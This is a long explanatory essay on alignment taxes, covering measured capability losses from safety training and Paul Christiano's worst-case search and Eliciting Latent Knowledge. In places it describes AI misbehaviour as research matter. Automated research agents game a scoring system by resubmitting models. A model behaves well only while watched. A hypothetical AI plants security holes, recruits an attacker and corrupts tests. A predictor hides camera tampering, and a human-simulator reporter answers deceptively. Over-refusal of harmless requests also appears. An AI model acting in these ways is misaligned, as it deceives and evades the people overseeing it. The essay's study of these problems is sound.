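Researchers have measured alignment taxes on real language models since 2021. Most of their figures are for what Leike calls performance taxes, measured as points lost on ordinary tests. The losses range from nothing to about half of a model's accuracy and seem to depend mostly on how developers carry out the training.

### The first measurements

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked alternative answers, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network rated highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this last step lowered the model's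 scores on several public tests, a loss the paper calls an alignment tax.

To remedy this, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model kept training on ordinary text prediction. The scores below are for the largest model (175 billion parameters), with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With original text mixed in |
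|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss on these four tests, but when DROP was given without worked examples, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and the mixture raised it only to 15.2. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on their smallest model, a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty did not restore the scores, even at 100 times the usual strength.

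Anthropic found that an alignment method's effect on performance can also depend on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested one of the simplest methods, a prompt that asks the model to behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt than without it, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On another test, Lambada, the prompt lowered performance slightly, by nearly the same amount regardless of size.

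*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern after actual training. It compared each model's average accuracy on seven tests with that of its raw version. Small models became much less accurate, a loss the paper called a severe "alignment tax". The two largest models improved on tests without worked examples and stayed level on tests with them, although trivia questions were an exception. The paper cautioned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

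Bai and colleagues also trained a model only to be helpful, which is a more realistic competitor than the raw model. People could provoke it into harmful answers far more easily than the model trained to be both helpful and harmless, which remained very helpful. But the two aims conflicted. A network trained to judge only helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger networks handled a mixture of both better.

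### The loss in reasoning models

The good results for large models left the question open for reasoning models, a newer kind that learns to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a broader set of mathematics problems, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

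| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless, but left it worse at these problems than it had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points and removed about half of the harmful answers. The tradeoff between safety and accuracy varied across models. On a second model, SafeChain lowered science accuracy by only one point and reduced the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third, it lowered accuracy by eight points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

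Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their procedure was deliberately simple, and its last stage used only safety examples, much like InstructGPT's reinforcement learning before OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. The result is good evidence that careless safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability, but it does not show how much would be lost with the best available method.

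### Why the loss occurs and how far it can fall

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills when it trains only on new ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, proposed a more specific explanation, based on earlier research suggesting that a few directions in a network's weights or internal activity largely govern whether it refuses. Ordinary training changes the weights in many more directions, and some of these changes may damage the parts that do the reasoning.

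They therefore restricted the change. LoRA, a standard technique for cheap fine-tuning, freezes each weight matrix W and learns only a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. With r = 1, a correction to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

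On models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA gave about the same safety as full training and kept reasoning close to its original level, and a rank of 1 was enough to do this. Performance fell slightly in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on two coding tests, and rose in others. The method did not work when the researchers started from a model trained to follow instructions instead of one trained to reason. Their theory predicts this failure, because under it a skill survives best when it is spread over many directions, as they take reasoning to be. They did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so the comparison covers only plain harmful requests.

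The safety examples themselves may be another cause. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would write. The model that lost only one point is related to the one that wrote SafeChain's chains of thought. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on this idea by revising safety data to fit the model. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety examples while an instruction steers it towards refusing. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this gave better safety than a common form of reinforcement learning, with comparable reasoning and much less training time.

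The most ambitious recent result comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who trained on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. Training moves the model's weights in the direction opposite to a gradient. If the product g_s·g_r is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces g_s with

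g_s′ = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

This projection removes only the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. In a model with two weights, suppose g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The correction stops the first weight from moving against reasoning and leaves the second weight's safety update unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing general reasoning ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies a similar projection when safety training follows a model's other training.

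The mathematical guarantee holds only to first order, for sufficiently small steps, and only for the kinds of reasoning represented in the training data. Sun and colleagues also measure the tax against the model's starting performance, so any improvement counts as zero tax, even though their training includes new reasoning problems. Suppose a model starts at 60%, reaches 62% with the combined training, and would have reached 65% with the reasoning problems alone. Its tax is zero by their definition, but it is three points behind a rival model trained without the safety part. They do compare a single step of combined training with a reasoning-only step, but making that comparison over a whole training run would be closer to what Christiano requires.

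The choice of tests can determine whether a model shows an alignment tax or a gain. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports five scores for each of four small models after safety training. On the four tests of knowledge and inference, no model lost more than 3.7 points, and some gained up to 3. On the fifth, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, every model gained between 9 and 14 points. Gemma-2-2B gained 0.7 points on average over all five tests, but lost 1.4 without TruthfulQA. It therefore shows a tax only if truthfulness is counted as part of alignment rather than as a capability. An average can also hide a large loss on one test. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in mean performance over a set of tests, so a 20-point drop on one test in ten would count as two points.

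Tests of knowledge also miss much of what annoys customers, such as refusals of harmless requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the usefulness lost on requests that a model could safely have answered. It compares the aligned model with its unaligned version in each language, so that a model's general weakness in a language is not attributed to alignment. Leike gave OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a commercial example. It launched with cautious restrictions that ruled out some legitimate uses, and competitors with fewer restrictions became more popular, though he noted that the competitors also differed in other ways.

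Two surveys disagree about how to interpret results like these. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause, and concludes that known remedies still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must worsen the other. The second view fits the newer evidence better. A slight loss is common, but a method that eliminates it on one set of tests is enough to refute the claim that safety training always lowers scores.

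### What the training itself costs

The final stage of InstructGPT's training used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, according to Ouyang and colleagues, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second.) Mixing in the original text roughly doubled the time this stage took, so about half of its computation, or less than 1% of GPT-3's, went towards protecting the test scores. OpenAI in effect traded a performance tax for a small development tax.

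Counting only the computation for a final run leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the contractors' work, which helps explain why Leike's rough estimate for the whole project was 5–20%. Some of these costs do not recur. OpenAI first needed nine months to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, but by the time Leike wrote in 2022, the process took about three because his team could reuse data and code.

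Alignment training that takes little compute can still severely reduce a model's performance. Huang and colleagues trained their model on the DirectRefusal dataset in ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips and on SafeChain in fifteen, but DirectRefusal reduced performance far more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that a method's complexity is also part of its alignment tax, since developers are more likely to adopt something that fits into their existing training. It proposes adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data, which requires no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

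AI systems can now do some of the development work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

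People still chose the failures, the tests and the rules, but the agents' best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal) of the gap to a perfect safety score. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

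An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for using the model, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus chips. On average they overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours, at a cost of about $130, whereas a human who spent the full eight hours developing an idea would cost $1,200. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Even so, the cost of finding a method for a well-defined failure seems to have fallen a great deal.

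Chen and colleagues checked for lost capability but did not try to estimate how much was lost. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions lay entirely below the original model's. On a test of 500 questions with accuracy near 60%, each interval would extend about 4.3 points either way, so a method could lower the score by eight points and still pass. Their summary accordingly describes general capability as "largely" preserved. They add that the methods may harm abilities the study did not measure.

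In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment-relevant training, but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap on automated audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected solutions that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more aware of being tested. The experiment suggests a low development tax, but the performance tax is unknown because the researchers gave no coding or mathematics scores for the resulting model.

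### When alignment makes a product better

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay, argues that researchers should look for alignment methods that make systems more useful, so that even a company with no interest in safety would need them to stay competitive. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which all the leading developers adopted because it made their models much easier to use.

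Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Bai and colleagues found that their alignment training improved the programming of models already specialised in code.

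These benefits come from properties that customers can see and want, such as following instructions and not inventing facts, and do not extend to everything people call alignment. InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but much more toxic text when prompted to be toxic. A model that obeys its user better is also more useful to a malicious user. One reader of the essay objected that if the people rating a model's answers rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, its capabilities would probably improve further. On that view, training for helpfulness has a negative tax, which hides the positive tax of training for harmlessness when the two are measured together.

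Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest safe transformative AI remained harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The essay's reply agreed. In a third reader's example of what a real tax might look like, an untrained model occasionally writes professional code with a deliberate hidden flaw, while the aligned model reliably writes beginner's code without one. Customers might well prefer the first model if they never found the flaw.

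### What the measurements leave out

The hidden flaw is closer to what Christiano worries about than an impolite answer is. His research aims to prevent *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers and resists correction. The measured taxes come from training models to refuse harmful requests, answer test questions honestly or follow instructions. None comes from training that assures developers a capable system would not turn against them given the chance.

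Christiano stated in *Returning to ARC* that "modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent". Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but he thinks this may produce a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. An AI with ambitious long-term goals could look even better, since it would do whatever made people willing to deploy it widely. Suppose one model does what its developers intend, and another behaves well only while it expects them to be watching. If both give the same answers in every test, they have the same measured alignment tax, although only the first satisfies the requirement.

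A small alignment tax shows that a method sacrifices little capability, but to meet the requirement the method must also work. Some of the methods Christiano has in mind should reduce capability very little, because they adjust only training details that do not affect competitiveness. Researchers study how these details influence a model's behaviour in new situations and then choose the most favourable settings. These methods will fail if very capable models learn to game their training whatever the settings. A critic who replied to Christiano was more pessimistic still. He thought current models behave much as one would expect if developers had trained them only for useful capabilities, and that recent security incidents had occurred at similar rates in all of them despite large differences in spending on alignment.

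The automated study comes somewhat closer to the problem because deception and power-seeking are among the ten failures it covers. But Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also expect the work to become more expensive. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train. Harder failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Nobody has yet measured the costs of other forms of assurance on a leading model, such as explaining how a network produces its behaviour.

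## How the requirement rules out proposals in worst-case search

Tests on present models cannot show whether a training method would prevent egregious misalignment in far more capable ones, so Christiano does much of his selection of methods on paper. In *My research methodology* (2021), he explains that most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn and how they change as they grow. He wanted a method that would work however those facts turned out, so he turned to a *worst-case search*, in which he looks for a competitive training method for which nobody can describe a plausible failure, rather than one that usually works.

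He accepted that no method might meet such a high standard, but he thought the standard could make the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one way a method could fail usually takes less time than working out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also study very simple cases, since the method has to work in those too, and they do not need to know what future AI will look like.

### Propose, refute, repair

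The search starts from an unaligned benchmark. Christiano proposes a method for training an aligned counterpart, then looks for a *failure story*, a plausible account of how the method produces a system that is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. One story of either kind is enough to reject the method. He then repairs or replaces it and starts again.

If he cannot find a failure story, he makes the method more precise, because it is easier to see how a detailed algorithm would fail than how a vague idea would. If he still cannot find one, somebody should build the algorithm and see how it works. If every method seems bound to fail, he adds detail to the failure stories. Some turn out to contradict themselves or known facts. Others lead him to adopt an explicit assumption, such as the strategy-stealing assumption, and to discard any story that violates it. If none of this helps,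 he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible, which he would count as another kind of success.

One can write the standard as two conditions. Let w be any plausible combination of facts about the world and about what networks learn. Let M be the proposed method and B the unaligned benchmark, with M's system about as capable as B's. For every w,

M does not produce an egregiously misaligned system in w, and

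cost of M in w ≤ (1 + ε) × cost of B in w,

where ε is a small overhead that Christiano does not fix. A failure story describes a w in which one of the conditions does not hold, or in which M's system falls well short of B's.

Stories about misalignment usually involve an AI that acts on knowledge its supervisors lack. Without the competitiveness requirement, a researcher could answer nearly all of them by forbidding the AI to use any knowledge that people cannot check, and the search would be over. But if that knowledge is valuable, a system that ignores it will be much less capable than the benchmark. A method can therefore fail either by producing a misaligned AI that uses the knowledge or by discarding the knowledge and becoming uncompetitive, so it has to let people use the knowledge safely.

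### Three proposals

Christiano illustrated the procedure with three proposals, each meant to fix a problem with the previous one. The first was human feedback, in a form close to his 2018 benchmark. An AI searches for plans whose predicted results, shown on video, people would rate highly.

The failure story develops Christiano's earlier worry that such a system would control the cameras instead of improving the world. If the AI's predictive model understands the world better than the people who rate the videos, some plans will gain influence in ways that the model recognises but people do not. The AI could use that influence to stage a scene that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano added details to test whether the story was coherent. For example, an AI asked to design a computing cluster might create security holes that nobody notices, send an innocent-looking email that enlists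 an outside attacker, and corrupt the tests of the cluster's performance. He thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. He rejected the method because the story was consistent with everything he knew.

Human feedback is inexpensive, so the competitiveness requirement plays no part in this story. The requirement does count against the obvious fix, which is to carry out only plans that people can understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered this fix in ARC's December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They worried that plans nobody can understand might be very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build systems that use them.

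In the next proposal, iterated amplification, people rate the plans with help from AI assistants, which can point out consequences the raters missed. The people and assistants together train a better assistant, which then helps train the next. The scheme depends on breaking a hard question into easier ones that the existing assistants can answer, and breaking those down in turn until a person can answer them alone.

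Some knowledge does not break down in this way. Christiano told Daniel Filan in an interview for an AI safety research podcast that one cannot work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by answering simpler questions, and that somebody has to go and look. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, stores many such facts in the network.

Christiano built a failure story on this observation and called the problem *inaccessible information*. In the story, an AI learns from a huge number of videos, as gradient descent tries many possible models of physics and keeps one that predicts well. The model can also predict events that no camera records, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are economically useful and have no close substitute. To check the model, people would have to retrace how the data support it. That work can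 be divided into pieces, such as summary statistics for each half of the data, but no assistant can supply them, because they are too large for the finished AI to memorise and take too much computation for it to reproduce on request. Christiano thought that a great many people might do the work by going through all the training data themselves, but a developer who had to pay them would hardly be competitive.

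Developers who refuse to use the model give up valuable predictions and fall behind, but trusting it brings back the earlier failure, in which a computer that nobody can see may be taking control of the cameras. The competitiveness requirement matters most here, because without it amplification could avoid this failure by ignoring everything that people and their assistants cannot verify.

*Imitative generalization*, the third proposal, changes what gradient descent searches for. Instead of a network that nobody understands, it looks for information that people can use. Christiano compared this to writing a reference manual. Let z be the manual and x₁, …, xₙ the data, for example the frames of a video. People use the manual, with help from AI assistants, to predict each frame. The search looks for the z that maximises

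log P(z) + log P(x₁ | z) + … + log P(xₙ | z),

where P(z) measures how plausible people find the manual before they see the data, and P(xᵢ | z) is the probability that they give to the correct frame when they use it. (In practice a learned model would stand in for the people, since nobody could ask them about every candidate.) The hope is that the best manual will let people predict the video and also tell whether somebody has tampered with the camera.

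The method is uncompetitive if a good manual is much harder to search for than a good network, and the search gets harder as the manual gets larger. Christiano told Filan that a manual written in ordinary text would make the method uncompetitive. A network with a billion weights can use them to represent a simulation, but a text containing a billion numbers would be much harder to search for. An image classifier may have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book, and this sort of knowledge also takes up far more space in words than in weights.

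Even if researchers find a compact format, the manual may describe the world in concepts that people do not use. Christiano imagined a manual that contains facts about atoms and a rule for reading the video off a simulation of them. Adding a passage about which atoms make up a person would lower P(z) without improving the predictions, so the search would leave it out. Someone using the manual would then know where the atoms were but be unable to tell which of them made up a person.

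This story contained a mistake, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of every atom in a world that includes the computer itself. Christiano found that he could fix the story, since the AI's concepts only have to be unfamiliar, not as fine-grained as atoms. Researchers could try to avoid the problem by accepting only manuals written in familiar concepts. But the benchmark has no such restriction and may produce a much better model, so this easy repair again risks making the method uncompetitive.

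### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues studied this problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The main part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes video from the vault and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions as in the human-feedback proposal. The search may find actions that stop a thief, but it may also find ones that replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera.

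If the predictor can correctly predict what a camera will show after somebody tampers with it, then it presumably has information about the tampering. To get at this information, we can add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to answer truthfully.

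The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand and hope that it will also answer honestly about harder ones. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video. They give the same answers about every scene that people understand. But if a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. When people mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator gets a better score because it reproduces their mistakes.

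The competitiveness requirement is part of the problem itself. Given a method for training a predictor, a solution has to produce a modified system that

- takes a similar amount of computation to train,
- takes a similar amount of time to run,
- predicts about as well when nobody asks it a question, and
- never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another one.

Only the condition about answers concerns honesty. The others rule out solutions that give honest answers but are too slow, require too many resources or produce models with too little knowledge. Christiano and colleagues wanted the extra computation to be small, and ideally to grow sublinearly with the benchmark's computation.

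### Changing the predictor or the reporter

One reader suggested rewarding the predictor during training for having internal parts that researchers can recognise, such as neurons that correspond to diamonds or robbers. An honest reporter would presumably be much easier to train for such a predictor. The objection was that the best way to make predictions may involve concepts that nobody recognises, so a developer who insists on familiar ones could end up with a worse predictor and lose to a competitor who does not. The method might still work in practice if the predictor were only slightly worse and developers agreed to accept that, but ARC was not looking for a solution that needed such an agreement.

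ARC was more tolerant of changes to the reporter because it hoped that training a reporter would take little computation compared with training a predictor, perhaps 10% as much. If training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, training the whole system takes 110. A technique that doubles the computation for the reporter raises the total to 120. A restriction that doubles the computation the predictor needs to reach the same accuracy raises it to 210. If the restricted predictor can never reach that accuracy, no amount of extra computation will make it competitive. So a competitive solution to ELK has to leave the predictor's training more or less unchanged.

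The 10% figure was a rough hope, not a measurement. If the reporter always used 10% as many resources as the predictor, it would fail the 2017 test of sublinear growth. But sublinear growth was only an ideal for ELK, and the discussion of the reporter's overhead treated even 20% as a fairly small loss.

### Two attempts to get an honest reporter

Another way to deal with the human simulator is to improve the humans. If AI assistants could teach people everything the predictor knows, people could label the difficult scenes correctly, and a reporter that simulated those people would give true answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that people could train such assistants safely. The assistants would speed up "doing science", the paper's loose term for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world.

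The counterexample in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" depends entirely on cost, because gradient descent may be more efficient than science. It compares a hypothetical, more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could be much more expensive to train. Suppose that a predictor costs 100 units and that teaching people everything it knows costs another 1,000. A developer who pays for all of the teaching spends eleven times as much as a rival who skips it. If the developer can afford only 10 units of teaching, people will understand only part of what the predictor knows, and a human simulator trained on their answers will miss any tampering that relies on the rest.

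When a reader asked whether free computation would solve ELK, the reply was that this proposal would probably still fail, for less obvious and stranger reasons. The researchers at ARC did not know of any solution that would work for arbitrarily capable systems and whose only flaw was needing too much computation. Finding one would have been major progress. The amount of computation required is therefore the simplest argument against the proposal, but ELK has other difficulties too.

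"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers using computation time to tell the two reporters apart. A human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video. The direct translator, which answers honestly, can look up what the predictor has already inferred, and this seems like less work. If it is, penalising reporters for the time they take should favour the direct translator.

But the computation a reporter needs to simulate a person depends on how people model the world, and it may stay the same as predictors grow. Translation may need more computation as predictors grow, because the answer to a simple question about the diamond could depend on more and more of the predictor's internal variables. Christiano and colleagues considered a predictor with 10¹³ of these variables. The figures below are invented, and they assume that translation takes 1% as much computation as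 the predictor and that simulating a person always takes 50,000 units.

| Predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | direct translator |
| 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | neither |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | human simulator |

The honest reporter always adds 1% to the computation needed to run the predictor, which most developers would happily accept. With the largest predictor, however, it uses 20 times as much computation as the dishonest reporter, so the penalty on computation makes training more likely to produce the dishonest one.

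This counterexample is weaker than the one about science. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, so a human simulator may need a lot of computation to do well. The direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as the predictor does. With sufficiently difficult questions in the training set, answering honestly might therefore take less computation than simulating a human. The authors could not rule this out and left it to further research. They were more excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other, an idea close to ARC's later work on explaining networks.

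### When a failure story is good enough

The procedure depends on what counts as plausible. Christiano sets a low bar, treating a story as "plausible until proven implausible". He told Filan that he was "pretty lax" and would accept a very unrealistic story if it presented a real challenge. He hoped there was some simple algorithm that never deliberately tries to kill people, and that simple cases would help him find it.

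Many of the stories are unrealistic. No one expects a neural network to simulate every atom, or to store its beliefs in a tidy diagram of variables and probabilities, as the predictor does in most of ARC's examples. Christiano answered in *My research methodology* that if a method fails when an AI thinks simply, it is unlikely to work when the AI thinks in a more complicated way. He knew of no alignment method that needed complexity to work. This is a reasonable defence of the examples as tests of principle, but it gives little idea of when a method would fail in practice. ARC acknowledges in its report that messiness could make a difference, and gives a caricature in which a method works for tidy predictors with fewer than 10⁹ parameters but might keep working for a messy AI until it had 10¹². That thousandfold difference could matter a great deal to developers, even if it doesn't affect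 a worst-case search.

Rohin Shah liked the general approach but asked how Christiano could tell when a story was compelling enough to abandon a method. People had raised problems for iterated amplification years earlier, such as how it could translate between two languages using people who each knew only one of them. Shah saw inaccessible information as mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection, so he wanted to know what had changed.

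Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail. Around 2016, he hoped the learning itself could take place within the tree of smaller questions. He then turned to more applied work, and by early 2018 he believed the method needed more fundamental additions. He also saw no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it. This suggests that a failure story can show that a method needs work, but researchers still have to judge whether to repair or abandon it. Christiano kept working on amplification for years after people first raised the problem, because he thought he might be able to fix it.

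Shah also pointed out that one could tell the same story about any method. Its designers overlook some circumstance, and the AI learns a rule that works in all the others they considered but fails disastrously in that one. Christiano agreed that the story was a legitimate starting point, but he would then try to make it more specific by asking what kind of model training had produced, why it did well in training, and why it would later decide to kill people. Sometimes the details are inconsistent and he drops the story. Nobody can fill in every detail, so at some point he has to decide that a story is plausible enough. Shah accepted this but doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's judgement.

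This problem is probably worse for stories in which a method needs too many resources. Critics of a story in which an AI deceives people can ask how it does so, and may find a contradiction. It is much harder to test a story in which learning something through science would take too many resources. Christiano and colleagues recognised this in a note to their counterexample. Someone might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But Christiano and colleagues did not see how to refute an opponent who simply answered "no" whenever someone suggested a way for people to learn a particular fact. The competitiveness requirement therefore makes it easy to reject a method and hard to show that the rejection was a mistake. This suits a search meant to avoid false hope, but it may also rule out methods that would have been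 competitive.

Christiano compared his approach to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers began by telling stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. Wei Dai asked why this comparison did not make him more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano answered that theorists can usually think of attacks on a practical system that its security proof does not cover, and that systems remain vulnerable mainly because people do not give security a high priority. He was also unsure how far the comparison held, because cryptographers defend against adversaries who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating one.

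### The odds in 2021

In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and wanted experimental work to continue in parallel. By December he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

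He based this optimism partly on experience with theoretical problems, where researchers surprisingly often find either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one. He also felt he had made a lot of progress over the previous ten years, and he had a strong intuition that people should be able to avoid egregious misalignment if they knew what they were doing. He compared such misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger. Carelessly written software may well allow this, but a programmer should be able to rule it out without knowing everything about compression.

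Christiano called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that it was the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet describe a way to avoid it concretely enough for an ordinary programmer to start writing the code. Christiano changed the wording but kept his view. He thought that even if most goals would lead to disaster when an AI pursued them hard enough, people's actual attempts to build useful AI might not. He admitted that his odds rested largely on intuition, and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about the approach.

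### Measuring the overhead

A method that works in theory may still be too expensive. Christiano gave the example of an argument showing that aligned training is harder than ordinary training by only a bounded amount. It would still matter a great deal whether aligned training was 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. For a $100 million project, the extra cost would be $1 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second. A theorist may be able to prove that the factor does not grow, but only experiments are likely to show how large it is. Christiano therefore wanted researchers to measure the overhead and how it changes with scale.

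Some of the other facts a method depends on may be easier to check than the overhead of alignment. For instance, an argument might assume that models can easily learn to predict certain human preferences. If a model from 2021 could do this, later models probably could too. But an overhead that is small in a small model may grow in larger models.

If Christiano and colleagues at ARC had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as a problem if any of them reported tampering. This improves the chance that at least one reporter is honest about a given danger, but it can quickly become expensive. If each reporter costs 10% as much to train as the predictor, ten of them double the cost of the project. The AI would also have to give up every safe action that set off a false alarm, and only trials could show how much less useful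 this would make it.

Christiano expected that even a really good algorithm would need practical work after the theory was finished. Developers would have to write and debug the code, collect data, and adapt the method to training procedures messier than the benchmark. He thought they would probably invest orders of magnitude more in this work than in the theory.

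## Whether any AI method can be given an aligned version at small extra cost

In his worst-case search, Christiano tests a proposed method against one unaligned benchmark at a time. In 2017 he described a much larger goal to Wei Dai and to Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. He wanted a way to turn whatever AI other people were likely to build into an aligned AI of similar power.

Taylor explained why this might be worth attempting. Safety researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent better AI technology than everyone else. An aligned system will therefore fall behind unless it uses the most effective technology already available. If an unaligned system is competent for some reason, researchers should try to build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason, or find out why they can't. For example, if the unaligned system is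 competent because gradient descent found weights that score well on some measure of competence, researchers should train the aligned system with gradient descent too, using a measure that covers both competence and alignment.

### The recipe and its quantifiers

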